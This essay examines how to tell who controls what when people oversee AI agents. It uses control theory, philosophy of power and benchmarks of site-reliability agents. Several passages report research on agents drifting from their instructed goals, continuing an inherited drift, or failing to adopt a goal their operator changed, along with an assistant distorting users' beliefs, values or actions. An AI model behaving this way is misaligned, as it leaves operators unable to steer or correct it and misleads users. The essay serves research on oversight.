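# Who is in control when humans and AI systems interact, and whether outputs can show it

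## What control is, and the two mistakes made about it

The joke began as a cartoon in the *Jester*, Columbia's campus humour magazine, in which a rat in a laboratory box tells another that it has the experimenter well trained, because he drops in a food pellet each time it presses the bar. *Wit, Wisdom, and Principles of Psychology* recounts that two undergraduates made the cartoon after the laboratory work in an introductory psychology course gave them the idea. The joke works because the rat describes the events correctly, and the experimenter, who thinks that he is training the rat, would describe the same events.

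Whether the experimenter or the rat is in control depends on what each could have done instead. The experimenter could have unplugged the feeder, required ten presses for a pellet, or ended the session, while the rat could only press or not press. Counting presses and pellets can't settle the question, since both sides agree on the count. Philosophers and political scientists have long argued over questions of this kind, and people now face them whenever they deal with AI systems. They read what a system writes, watch what it does, and conclude that it is or isn't in control of something. Or they see the work come out well and conclude that they are in control of the system. Either conclusion can be wrong, and how it goes wrong depends on what control is.

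### A working definition

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined control in *Elbow Room*, his 1984 book on free will, and his definition is still a good starting point. A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. "Can" makes control an ability, which A may have even while doing nothing. "Whichever" means A must be able to produce a range of states, so someone who can only make a car stop does not control it. "Wants" excludes a falling rock that stops the car, because a rock has no preferences. "Normal" limits the range to B's normal states, so a driver can control a car without being able to make it fly.

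Control in this sense requires more than causation. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, illustrates the difference with ballistic trajectories and remote control. Someone who throws a stone causes its whole flight but can't change it after letting go. A drone pilot can change the drone's flight, but Dennett points out that all of the pilot's work depends on feedback, meaning current information about the effects of each push of the joystick. If the video link fails, the pilot still causes things to happen to the drone but can't choose which.

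Control also comes in degrees, and there is more than one way to measure it. *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* counts how many configurations of a network of on/off variables an intervener can reach by flipping some of the variables. A network of $N$ variables has $2^N$ configurations, so from any starting point there are $2^N - 1$ others to reach. The fraction of these that the intervener can reach measures how fully the intervener satisfies Dennett's "whichever". With three variables, there are seven other configurations. An intervener who can reach all seven from any starting point meets the control theorist's standard, and one who can only ever reach three scores 3/7.

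That count omits whether the network stays in a configuration after reaching it, since its own dynamics may move it out again at the next step. *The contours of control* measures how often an agent carries out an intention across a large and well-chosen set of possible circumstances. A driver who keeps her lane only on dry, empty roads scores lower than one who would also keep it in a crosswind. In *Power*, the political theorist Lukes (2005) similarly distinguishes an ability that holds only in present conditions from one that holds across many, and he widens John Locke's definition of power to include the power to resist a change. For most purposes, then, control can be defined as the ability to bring something into a chosen state and keep it there despite other influences on it.

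In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This definition concerns what people can get done, whatever they command. Their example is a farmer who has a great harvest but will remain hungry because he can't cook. It follows that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, for instance when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts. This usefully corrects the usual picture, in which an A controls a B. But they also call being in control an active state, which requires someone or something to be performing actions, and this is hard to reconcile with calling it an ability. Lukes argues the opposite, that a person has even more power if others anticipate her reactions and she gets the outcome she wants without acting.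 Lukes seems right on this point, because an ability exists whether or not anyone is using it.

### Influence, agency, oversight, responsibility

In ordinary speech, people often blur control with related ideas. On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, tsvibt (2022) put "influence", "supervise" and "steer" in a single list of dozens of related words. Four distinctions matter most for what follows.

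Influence means affecting an outcome without being able to choose it. Pollsters, in an example from Lukes, can influence an election without intending to. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* draws much the same distinction for a person's goals. Someone else may only influence her goals or may be able to decide them, and someone who can decide them has that ability even while letting her go on as she likes.

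Agency means acting on one's own goals and one's own picture of the world. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) gives two conditions for this. The person would not have acted without the intention, and with it she would also have acted in other similar circumstances. A stowaway meets both conditions but has no control over the ship's course. According to the same paper, agency can be rich or narrow, and the extent to which a system controls its own actions can also vary, so a system with rich agency need not have much control over its actions, or the reverse.

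Oversight is an assignment. Somebody has the job of watching and, if need be, of stepping in. A lifeguard whose whistle nobody can hear above the surf is overseeing the swimmers and does not control them. Writers on AI risk often pass over this gap. Chin and colleagues cite several definitions on which people lose control of an AI system when their oversight of it fails, which takes for granted that the oversight gave them control to begin with. (What it takes for oversight to do so is a large question of its own.)

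Finally, responsibility concerns who has to answer for an outcome. If a dog slips its lead and bites someone, its owner has to answer for the bite even though she wasn't controlling the dog at the time. There are several kinds of responsibility. Pink (2019) ties power to causal responsibility, which belongs to whatever determines an outcome, so even a falling tree can have it. *Nobody to Shoot*, a dialogue between the theorists Lukes and Hayward, separates moral responsibility, which means being open to blame or praise, from political responsibility for outcomes to which many people contribute without anyone necessarily being at fault. A person can have political responsibility with very little control.

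### AI agents and the people around them

An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text) that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a goal over many steps. If a firm uses an agent to tidy its customer list, the firm is the operator, the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent. An employee whose job is to watch the agent, and to stop or correct it when necessary, is the overseer. Before deleting 400 entries, the agent may show her a permission prompt, which is a request that a person approve one action before the agent carries it out. In a small firm the operator and the overseer may be the same person, and sometimes nobody watches the agent.

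"Agent" is an industry term here and doesn't imply any particular degree of agency. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets goals from the system it uses to reach them, and an AI agent may be both. The program is the firm's system for tidying the list. They would also treat it as an entity if its behaviour were goal-directed enough, without first asking whether it is conscious.

An agent's outputs are everything it produces that others can observe, and they can be divided into reports, actions and effects. A report is what the agent writes about itself or its work, such as a message that the duplicates are gone. An action is what it does through its tools, here the delete command. Effects are the visible changes that follow: the list is shorter, and perhaps a customer stops getting invoices. The report may be false, and the agent may not have caused the effect, since a colleague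 who edited the same list that morning may have removed the customer. A permission prompt is also a report, about an action that hasn't happened yet, so an overseer who relies on its wording has not seen the action she is approving.

### The exercise fallacy and the vehicle fallacy

In *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), Anthony Kenny described two mistakes about power. One is trying to reduce a power to its exercise, and the other is trying to reduce it to its vehicle, which is whatever gives a thing the power. For example, whisky has the power to intoxicate. The alcohol in it is the vehicle, and somebody getting drunk is the exercise. An unopened bottle has the power in full. Kenny found the first mistake in Hume, who thought the distinction between a power and its exercise wholly frivolous, and the second in Descartes, who tried to identify the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties.

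Peter Morriss took the argument into political theory in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), and Lukes gives examples from the social sciences. Lukes argues that political scientists such as Robert Dahl and Nelson Polsby committed the exercise fallacy when they equated power with prevailing in the decisions they could observe. Military analysts commit the vehicle fallacy when they measure power by counting weapons. The United States had military superiority in Vietnam and in post-war Iraq, but it did not have the power that a count of its weapons suggested.

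It is the exercise fallacy to conclude that an overseer has no control because she has never pressed the off switch, and the vehicle fallacy to conclude that she has control because the switch exists. The switch may work perfectly and still be useless to her if she learns of the 400 deletions an hour later. Even if she can press it in time, she can choose only one state, off, while Dennett's definition requires that she can choose whichever state she wants. A permission prompt gives her somewhat more control, since she can approve or refuse each step, but she is still choosing among the actions the agent proposes.

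Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, objects that the vehicle fallacy is not a fallacy if resources are measured relationally. The power of money, for instance, depends on how it is distributed. One could measure the switch the same way, together with the agent's speed, the delay before news of an action reaches the overseer, and any other running copies of the agent. That list might well show how much control she has. But it would then describe what she is able to do under given conditions, which is the capacity Morriss asked for, so Dowding and Morriss seem to disagree less than the objection implies. Menge's *The role of power in social explanation* gives a reason to doubt that a shorter list would be enough. It argues that neither force nor resources nor collective acceptance identifies a causal capacity that stays stable when social conditions change. By the same reasoning,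 a switch can give an overseer a good deal of control in one office and hardly any in another.

Lukes grants that seeing someone exercise a power can be evidence that they have it, and that counting resources can be a clue to who has it.

### The two mistakes

With AI systems, one mistake is to infer from the outputs whether a system has control, which confuses having the power to control events with visibly exercising it. An observer may conclude that an agent is steering events because it reports that it "decided" to reorganise the list, or because its actions look purposeful, although a person may have dictated every step. An observer may also conclude that an agent could not do otherwise because it has only ever done as instructed.

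People make the other mistake about themselves: the results are good, so they take themselves to be in control. Brian Barry, a political philosopher, worked out what is wrong with this inference in an article that Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, discuss. Call "luck" the probability that someone gets what he wants without trying, and "decisiveness" the amount by which trying raises that probability. Then

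$$P(\text{success if one tries}) = \text{luck} + \text{decisiveness}.$$

Suppose an agent finishes 98 of 100 tasks as the overseer wishes while she reads and rules on every permission prompt. If 97 would have gone well with her approving everything unread, her luck is 0.97 and her decisiveness is 0.01. She would see the same 98 if her luck were 0.50 and her decisiveness 0.48. The results show only the sum, and to find the split she would have to know what happens when she doesn't try. Sunrise, an example Chin and colleagues also use, is the limiting case. Anyone who wants the sun to come up gets their wish daily, with luck of practically 1 and decisiveness of 0, but has no control over the sun. Power in Barry's sense is a stricter standard than decisiveness, because he measures it by how much opposition a person can overcome, and an agent that already does what the overseer wants puts up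 none.

Lukes and Haglund question the distinction between luck and power. Dowding had used it to argue that capitalists are "systematically lucky", because politicians look after their interests without capitalists having to act. Lukes and Haglund reply that a single good outcome may be luck, but when outcomes keep matching someone's interests, chance is not a plausible explanation and unequal power often is. This is a good objection, and part of it applies to AI agents. An agent that does what its overseer wants month after month is not doing so by accident. But the reason may be the control held by the people who trained the model or the operator who wrote its instructions, rather than any control of hers. Dowding separates power from luck by looking at what happens when someone's interests are challenged, because only the powerful can then respond. An overseer whose agent has never done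 anything she objected to therefore does not yet know whether she has power over it or is merely lucky.

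## Why behaviour can hide what a system controls

A machine may meet constant opposition, but if it counteracts that opposition well, the thing it controls hardly changes, and an observer may not notice that it controls anything. For example, a thermometer in a room may read 20 degrees all winter because a thermostat keeps a furnace running hard, or because the room is in the middle of a large, well-insulated building.

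### A feedback controller, step by step

A thermostat, like Dennett's drone pilot, depends on feedback: it compares a measurement with a target and acts on the difference. Richard Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, reduces such a device to two equations:

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = k(R - P), \qquad P = O + D$$

Here $P$ is the controlled variable, the quantity that the controller acts to keep near the reference value $R$. The output $O$ is the controller's action, and the disturbance $D$ is every other influence on $P$. In a car's cruise control, $P$ is the car's speed, $R$ is the speed the driver chose, $O$ is the engine's contribution, and $D$ is the effect of hills and wind.

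The first equation describes the controller. Its output changes at a rate proportional to the error, $R - P$, and $k$ sets how fast. The second equation describes the surroundings, where output and disturbance add together.

Suppose $R$ is 0, the output starts at 0, and the disturbance jumps to 5 and stays there. $P$ is then 5 and the error is −5, so the output begins to fall at a rate of $5k$ per second. As the output falls, $P$ falls with it, the error shrinks, and the output changes more slowly. When $O$ reaches −4, $P$ is 1 and the rate is a fifth of what it was. The output stops changing only when $P$ is 0, which requires $O = -5$. At $t$ seconds after the jump, $P = 5e^{-kt}$. With $k = 100$, $P$ is about 1.8 after a hundredth of a second and 0.03 after five hundredths.

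Someone who arrives a second later finds $P$ at 0 and the output at −5, with no sign that the two are related. Kennaway points out that the controller works from $P$ and $R$ alone, without measuring $D$, so it would respond the same way to any other disturbance of size 5, including one that nobody had thought of.

### The missing correlation

Kennaway next made the disturbance vary smoothly and at random, keeping $R$ at 0 and $k$ at 100, and simulated 1,000 seconds. He then computed the correlation between each pair of variables.

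| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes, from disturbance to variable | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | No, only by way of the controlled variable | −0.999 |

He treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in these simulations. The correlation is therefore almost perfect where there is no direct link and absent where there is one, which is the reverse of what an observer would expect.

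The equations explain the first figure. With $R = 0$, the controlled variable is proportional to the rate at which the output changes. A quantity that ends where it began has zero correlation with its own rate of change, because it passes through every value as much on the way up as on the way down. The proof takes one line:

$$\int_a^b x\,\frac{dx}{dt}\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[x(b)^2 - x(a)^2\right] = 0 \quad \text{if } x(a) = x(b).$$

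The second figure, the correlation between the disturbance $D$ and the controlled variable $P$, measures how good the controller is. Since $P = O + D$, and $O$ and $P$ don't correlate, this correlation equals the standard deviation of $P$ divided by that of $D$. In the simulation $D$ varied 23.2 times as much as $P$, so the correlation was 1/23.2, or 0.043. A controller that let $P$ vary half as much under the same disturbance would halve the correlation. An observer who looks for the effect of the disturbance on the controlled variable will find only the part the controller failed to cancel.

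People produce the same pattern. *The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979) describes a task with three cursors on a screen, in which an invisible disturbance slowly moves each cursor from side to side. A volunteer with a single handle, which affects all three, picks one cursor and holds it still for about a minute. The correlation between the handle and that cursor is typically around 0.1, while the correlation between the handle and the disturbance is 0.995. Someone relying on these correlations would dismiss the cursor, the only thing the volunteer was watching, and conclude that the disturbance, which he couldn't see, caused his movements. Powers concluded that all of the life sciences had been using the wrong model of behaviour. One tracking task is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but the narrower point about correlations doesn't depend on it.

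### The Faithfulness assumption

Researchers who infer causes from data without running experiments usually make an assumption called Faithfulness. They draw the variables as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Under Faithfulness, two variables have zero correlation, with or without other variables held fixed, only where the arrows require it. Kennaway sums this up as "no causation without correlation".

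In most settings the assumption is reasonable. A drug might raise a patient's heart rate directly and also lower it by relieving pain. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the drug and the heart rate would show no correlation. But the slightest change in either effect would bring the correlation back, so researchers treat exact cancellation as too unlikely to worry about.

A controller's function is to cancel disturbances, so the cancellation is not a coincidence. Changing $k$ or collecting more data doesn't restore the correlation between the output and the controlled variable. (Strictly, only this pair breaks Faithfulness. The correlation between the disturbance and the controlled variable never quite reaches zero, though in a good controller it is too small to notice.) A method that assumes Faithfulness will conclude that the output and the controlled variable have no direct connection,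 even though each directly affects the other.

Defenders of these methods can reply that the standard versions were never meant to handle loops, since they require that arrows never lead back to where they started. Kennaway grants this, then examines several proposals that do allow loops or changes over time. He finds that the control systems he describes don't meet the assumptions of any of them.

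His survey is more than a decade old, and later work has only partly filled the gap. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (2021) gives ways to identify perfect adaptation, a closely related behaviour in which the response to a lasting change dies away. These methods use experimental data, and one also uses background knowledge and a form of Faithfulness. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a suite of tests for methods that infer causes from time series, includes violations of Faithfulness, but it creates them by tuning two causal routes to cancel, as in the drug example. It leaves other kinds of violation to future work, so a method could do well on these tests and still fail on a thermostat.

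### The test for the controlled variable

Powers proposed the test for the controlled variable as a way to find out what a system controls. The experimenter first guesses what the system controls. The guess must be something that can vary, such as a car's speed rather than the car itself. The experimenter then disturbs that variable and compares the result with the change expected if nothing resisted. If the variable moves about as far as predicted, the test ends without finding a control system. If it moves much less, something is opposing the disturbance, and the experimenter next tries to find out what.

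Powers imagines a life-sized statue that barely tilts when someone pushes it. There may be an iron rod behind it, in which case the prediction that it would tilt further was wrong because it left out the rod. Or the base may tilt west whenever someone pushes the statue east, always by just enough to keep it standing. That looks like a control system, and wires may lead from the motors under the base to a box a few yards away.

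Powers also requires finding the sensor. A controller has to measure what it controls, so blocking the right sensor should stop the control. In his story, the experimenter covers a photocell near the statue, and the floodlights come on because the photocell was for the lighting. When the experimenter disconnects four strain gauges in the base, the statue tips over. The gauges measure where the weight presses on the base, so the motors were controlling the position of that weight. This kept the statue upright as a consequence, but an onlooker would have thought the motors were controlling its uprightness.

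A wrong guess can also hide control altogether. In the cursor task, a volunteer could keep two cursors level with each other while both drifted across the screen. An observer who watched only one cursor would see it wander and might conclude that nobody was controlling anything.

### An agent that keeps a server running

Operators increasingly use AI agents to keep systems running, according to *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 90 problems in which testers break a live system on purpose. Suppose a firm gives an agent this job and its web server stays up for a month. That is weak evidence that the agent did anything. There may have been no faults, or they may have been handled by Kubernetes, widely used software that runs programs across several machines and replaces programs that crash. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), another benchmark, verifies each fault after injecting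 it because these recovery mechanisms may mask it.

To apply Powers's test, the firm must first choose a measure of "running", such as the share of customers' requests that the server answers within 2.5 seconds. A tester then disturbs this share, for instance by installing a buggy update, and needs to predict how far it would fall if the agent did nothing. The best way to predict this is to run the server again with the same fault and no agent.

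Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, do this on a larger scale. They put an agent in charge of a live application, activate it every two minutes, and inject about sixty faults over an hour. They then compare the total number of failed and slow requests with the total from a run in which no agent acts. Because the test software removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, someone who checked only at the end of the run would find the application healthy and might credit the agent. Tian and colleagues therefore count a repair only if the agent acted on an affected service before the software removed the fault and the records confirm that the service recovered.

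By that standard the agents had little control. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and even this overstates its control. A third of the credit for each fault goes to grouping its alerts correctly and another third to naming its cause, so an agent that never repaired anything could still score 66.7. The agents often managed those two steps but almost never completed a repair in time. The fault schedule was deliberately harsh, with about six faults active at once. On SREGym, where each problem is a separate incident, Tian and colleagues report that frontier agents fixed up to 78.5% of problems. An agent may well be able to control a server when faults come one at a time but not when six are active at once.

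The tester checks the sensor last, by cutting the agent off from alerts, measurements and logs and injecting the fault again. If the server recovers as quickly as before, something other than the agent was restoring it. If it doesn't, the tester still has to find out which measurement matters. Suppose the agent relies on a health check, a small program that reports every minute whether the server is up. The tester can make the health check report a failure while the server is fine. If the agent responds by restarting the healthy server, causing an outage, it is controlling the reading and not the service. Kennaway gives the example of a candle next to a thermostat. The furnace cuts back, so the thermostat gets no warmer and the rest of the room gets colder.

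### Finer sampling

Kennaway's table compares the output and the controlled variable at the same moment, which a critic could fairly call crude. With $R = 0$ and $k = 100$, the output changes at a rate of exactly $-100P$, so anyone who recorded both variables often enough and precisely enough would find a correlation of −1 between that rate and $P$.

Kennaway concedes the general point in discussing a capacitor, an electrical component whose current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage across it. The current and the voltage have zero correlation. But if one samples a smoothly varying voltage at short intervals and plots it against the current, the points trace visible curves. If the intervals are long enough for the voltage to change unpredictably between samples, the points form a shapeless cloud, and no statistical method can recover the relation from them.

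So patient observation sometimes works, but the observer must know which variables to record, sample them quickly, and measure the error with a precision finer than the error itself, which is smallest when control is best. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the observer can measure 90% of the variation in the disturbance. Output and disturbance add up to $P$ by definition, but the output plus the measured part of the disturbance correlates with $P$ at only 0.132, because the unmeasured part is about seven times as large as the variation in $P$.

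### A ball in a bowl

A ball at the bottom of a bowl also resists a push, but the bowl does not control it. Kennaway excludes such cases by definition. A control system draws on a source of energy to hold a variable at its reference value. A nail can also stop things from moving, but it uses no energy source to do so. He adds that the two also behave differently. Under a steady push, the ball comes to rest a little way up the side, so its position correlates with the force on it. In the worked example, by contrast, $P$ went back to 0 while the disturbance was still 5.

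This difference doesn't hold between every controller and every bowl. Some controllers produce an output proportional to the error itself, as in the model of human and animal behaviour that Marken sets out in *The Study of Living Control Systems*. Such a controller needs some remaining error to produce any output. If the output is 100 times the error, with $R = 0$ and $D = 5$, then $P$ settles at 5/101, or about 0.05, and stays there like the ball on the slope. A nail, by contrast, moves so little that most instruments would detect no movement.

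Powers's last step, blocking the system's sensor, is a better test in these cases. A controller stops working when its sensor is blocked, but a ball in a bowl has no sensor to block. Changing the reference value also helps. A thermostat can be set to hold the room at 18 degrees instead of 20, but the ball will only come to rest somewhere else if someone reshapes or tilts the bowl.

Marken also recalls an older test, from William James in 1890. Iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet, but a card in the way stops the filings, while Romeo climbs over the wall. The test suits systems that have several ways to reach a goal. A tester could take away an agent's restart command, for example, and see whether it reverses the faulty update instead. But the test is too strict as a general test for control. A thermostat whose furnace has broken down can't find another way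 to heat the room, even though it was controlling the temperature before the breakdown.

### An agent that changes its target

A thermostat's reference value is set with a dial, but a language model has no identifiable part that holds one. If an agent has a reference value, it comes from the agent's training, its instructions and the text it has processed so far, and it may shift as that text grows. There might then be no reference value for the test to find.

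Experiments in *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) support this worry. Two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, had to keep a number near a target for 100 steps while random changes of between −5 and +3 moved it. In this and three related tasks, the models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then went wrong, for instance by driving a quantity far past its target or repeating their earlier actions whatever the result. Both models are small and date from 2024.

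The early success would have been poor evidence of control in any case. The random changes average −1, so a program that ignored the number and added 1 at every step would stay on target on average. If it started at the target, its typical deviation would take about fifteen steps to reach 10, the edge of the permitted band, and until then an observer might easily mistake it for a controller.

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from the goal in its instructions. The *Technical Report* (2025) found some drift in every agent it evaluated, but newer models hold to a goal better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models, mostly from 2025, in a simulation where an agent trades shares to maximise profit while messages press it to favour companies with low emissions. All except GPT-4o mini kept to the goal for 30 steps with hardly any drift. But several of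 them continued the drift when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. In another experiment, the researchers changed the goal in the agent's standing instructions partway through, and Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new one. Some models identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully, so an agent's report of its goal is a poor guide to its reference value.

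A system can control a variable even while its reference value changes. When Kennaway varied the reference value $R$ at random, $P$ followed it with a correlation of 0.998, and the output went on cancelling the disturbance. An observer who couldn't see $R$ would notice only that $P$ kept moving. With a software agent, a tester can get around this by saving the agent's state and restarting it many times from the same point, sometimes with a disturbance and sometimes without. Any later difference between the two groups of runs, beyond the usual randomness of a language model, is due to the disturbance. If the agent's target changes faster than the agent can act on it, the agent doesn't keep the variable at any value, and the tester should conclude that the agent doesn't control that variable.

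### How far an intervention reaches

Passive observation, even over a long period, can fail to show that a system controls something. An intervention, which is a deliberate change to one part of the system to see what the rest does, can reveal it. But interventions don't always reveal control, and observation sometimes does. For example, suppose a bad update goes out one night when the automatic recovery is known to be off, and the agent reverses the update within minutes. The firm has then learned something about what the agent controls without arranging an experiment.

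Interventions can also miss control that exists. Kennaway warns that a disturbance must be of a size and speed that the system can handle, because a tester who overwhelms a controller sees it only when it can't work. An agent that wakes every two minutes may miss a thirty-second outage, and would fail a test made up of such outages even though it copes well with ten-minute ones. Someone who could act but chooses not to would also fail.

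A system that passes the test has kept one variable near one value despite the disturbances the tester tried. Under Dennett's stricter definition, a controller must be able to bring about whichever state it wants. A tester can get closer to checking this by giving the agent a different target, such as a lower running cost with slower responses, and then disturbing the server again. If the agent passes again, it can hold more than one value, but the test doesn't show who chooses the value. Kennaway notes that in industrial controllers, the reference value may come from a dial that an operator sets or from the output of another controller. Similarly, the agent may control the server while the operator controls the agent's target by changing its instructions. When two controllers act on each other, both can pass the test.

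## Who is in charge when each side steers the other

Two people can act as controllers on each other using only a pair of rubber bands. Powers described the demonstration in a 1973 book, and *Do it yourself* (Runkel, 2003) gives instructions for it. A subject and an experimenter hook their fingers through opposite ends of two equal rubber bands knotted together. The subject has agreed to keep the knot over a dot on the table between them. The experimenter then moves her finger slowly, in any pattern she likes.

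Let $S$ and $E$ be the positions of the subject's and the experimenter's fingers, measured from the dot. Because the bands are equal, the knot lies halfway between the fingers, at

$$K = \frac{S + E}{2}.$$

If the subject holds still while the experimenter pulls back six inches, the knot moves three inches. To keep the knot over the dot, the subject needs $K = 0$, which requires $S = -E$, so his finger must always be directly across the dot from the experimenter's and at the same distance from it.

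The subject controls the knot, while the experimenter controls the subject's hand. She can put his finger wherever she likes by putting her own at the opposite point, and can even make him write a word. Because $S = -E$ is a half-turn about the dot, if they sit across a table from each other and she writes the word normally from her side, his finger writes it the right way up from his. He may not know what he has written, because he is watching the knot.

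Either side could correctly claim to be in control, because "who is in control?" has no answer until someone names the variable being controlled. The same is true in the *Jester* cartoon, where the rat controls when the next pellet comes and the experimenter controls how many presses it takes.

The experimenter's control of the hand depends on the subject's aim. If he holds the knot at a point $R$ other than the dot, his finger goes to $S = 2R - E$. When he holds it one inch to the left of the dot, his finger ends up two inches to the left of where she expects it, so her word keeps its shape but is written in the wrong place. Runkel also has the subject move the knot slowly in a circle while the experimenter keeps disturbing it. A pen in the subject's loop then draws neither a circle nor anything the experimenter had in mind. If he loses interest in the knot, she no longer controls his hand.

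### What onlookers make of it

In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed people a 32-second video of the demonstration, with pens in the loops so that both hands drew on a whiteboard. They asked what the person on the left had been told to do. None of 102 visitors to university open days answered correctly. In an online version, 26 of the 203 people who had never seen the demonstration did. Most of the others thought he was drawing something, copying the other person or doing the opposite.

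In a third study, Willett and colleagues tested whether viewers had been looking in the wrong place. They told some viewers to watch the knot and others to watch the pen. Five of 40 knot-watchers answered correctly, against four of 39 pen-watchers, so telling people to watch the knot clearly wasn't enough. Better attention might still help somewhat, because the comparison is small and the knot-watchers rated the time they had spent on the knot at only about 5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

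Willett and colleagues also built a computer model that received only the knot's position and moved its pen to keep the knot in place. Its pen movements correlated with the subject's at 0.98, although it had no picture to draw. This shows that controlling the knot is enough to produce the kangaroos, but not that the subject was doing so, since a program built to mirror the other pen should fit about as well. Runkel separates the two explanations by using a piece of cardboard to hide either the experimenter's hand or the knot. Hiding the hand makes no difference to someone who is controlling the knot, but hiding the knot ruins his performance.

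*Portable PCT Demonstrations* (Clark, Cziko and colleagues, 1993) reports that almost everyone who plays the experimenter says or implies that they are causing the subject's behaviour. This report is based on impressions from teaching rather than measurement. The experimenters' claim is a fair description of the subject's hand movements, and they go wrong only if they conclude that the subject isn't controlling anything.

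### A heater against a cooler

In the rubber-band game, the two people want different things about different variables. Suppose instead that two controllers want different values of the same one. A room would be at 20 degrees if left alone. A heater aims at 22 degrees and can add at most 10. A cooler aims at 18 and can remove at most 15. Each works like Kennaway's controller, changing its output at a rate proportional to its error, and they have the same gain $k$. With $H$ for the degrees added and $C$ for the degrees removed,

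$$T = 20 + H - C, \qquad \frac{dH}{dt} = k(22 - T), \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = k(T - 18).$$

At 20 degrees both errors are 2, so both outputs rise at the rate $2k$ and cancel. If $k$ is 0.1 per minute, each machine raises its output by 0.2 degrees a minute, and the room stays at 20, which is neither machine's target.

After 50 minutes the heater reaches its limit of 10 degrees. The cooler is also at 10, but the room is still 2 degrees above the cooler's target of 18, so the cooler keeps increasing its output. Half an hour later the room is within a tenth of a degree of 18. It settles there with the heater adding 10 degrees and the cooler removing 12. If the heater had been off, the cooler would have needed to remove only 2.

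For those first 50 minutes, a thermometer doesn't show the conflict. The test for the controlled variable would also mislead. If someone opens a window well into the stalemate and the room drops to 17, the heater speeds up, the cooler backs off, and the temperature returns to 20. The tester would conclude that a controller has a reference value of 20, but none does. Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960), in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, called such a value a virtual reference level. They suggested demonstrating it by having a volunteer follow two joined fingers with one of his own, then moving the two fingers apart in different ways. They report that the volunteer commonly settles on a virtual reference level and finds it difficult to pick one finger and ignore the other.

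The cooler won because it had more capacity, since the two machines had equal gain and equally strong errors. The heater still matters because offsetting it uses most of the cooler's capacity, leaving 3 degrees in reserve. If a hot afternoon added 5 degrees, the room would return to 20, with both machines running at full capacity.

Runkel describes the same conflict with rubber bands. Two people each try to hold the knot over their own dot, and the dots are a quarter of an inch apart. He says that if both insist, a band must break. That is right only for controllers that allow no lasting error. Others can settle. If each machine's output were twice its error, the heater's and cooler's outputs would both level off at 4 degrees, and the room would stay at 20 indefinitely.

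### Three ways to steer a controller

Conflict wastes effort, which someone may eventually notice, for example in a higher electricity bill. But a person can steer a controller without fighting it. The experimenter's disturbances moved the subject's hand but left the knot where he wanted it. To move the knot as well, she could change what he perceives, change his reference value, or take over his action.

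Perception mattered even in the video that Willett and colleagues used. Their model fitted best when they assumed that the subject was holding the knot 32 pixels to one side of the dot and 10 pixels off vertically, while his pen ranged over about 155 pixels in all. They concluded that he saw the board at an angle, so the knot appeared to be over the dot when it wasn't. Anyone who could choose his viewpoint could have chosen where the knot went, and the subject would have worked hard to keep it there.

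The experimenter might change the subject's reference value by asking him to hold the knot an inch to the left. In a 1973 article, *Feedback: Beyond Behaviorism*, Powers imagined pushing sideways on the arm of a soldier standing at attention. A push that would raise a limp arm by 30 degrees moves the soldier's arm by about 1 degree, because he resists. But if he is ordered to point at a passing helicopter, his arm follows it across the sky, and the pilot can move the arm anywhere without touching it or meeting any resistance.

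Taking over the action means grabbing the subject's wrist. He will probably resist if he still cares about the knot. But he may be glad of the help, and then he will stop resisting and perhaps stop watching.

Powers and colleagues warned in 1960 that anyone who tries to control people by controlling what they need is likely to end up "treated as a disturbing variable in process of being removed". This seems right when people can feel the interference. It is less reassuring when they are given a false perception or a new goal, because a control system acts on these instead of resisting them. In 1973 Powers went further and doubted that people could ultimately condition one another, arguing that they determine their own goals at every level but the highest. The psychologist Hayne Reese replied that the model doesn't specify where most reference signals come from, so it can't rule out that other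 people set them. Reese had the stronger argument, since in Powers's own example an officer sets the soldier's goal with one sentence.

### Steering in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in ordinary use of an AI assistant. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. They don't use control theory, but the three parts of their definition correspond fairly well to the three ways to steer a controller. One of their examples is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

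| Way to steer | With a thermostat | With the person deciding about the forest | Kind of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change what it perceives | Put a candle beside it | Lead her to believe that the forest is scrubland | Reality |
| Change its reference value | Turn the dial | Pressure her into putting economic needs above the environment | Value judgment |
| Take over its action | Switch the furnace by hand | Draft her public comment and get her position wrong | Action |

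The match isn't perfect. Telling someone that her partner is "toxic" may change what she perceives, what she values, or both, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments of character can fall under either heading. A deeper difference is that control theory doesn't treat one reference value as more authentic than another. A thermostat's setting counts the same no matter who chose it. Sharma and colleagues need a person's own values as a standard, by which they mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences, and those principles are hard to see in a chat.

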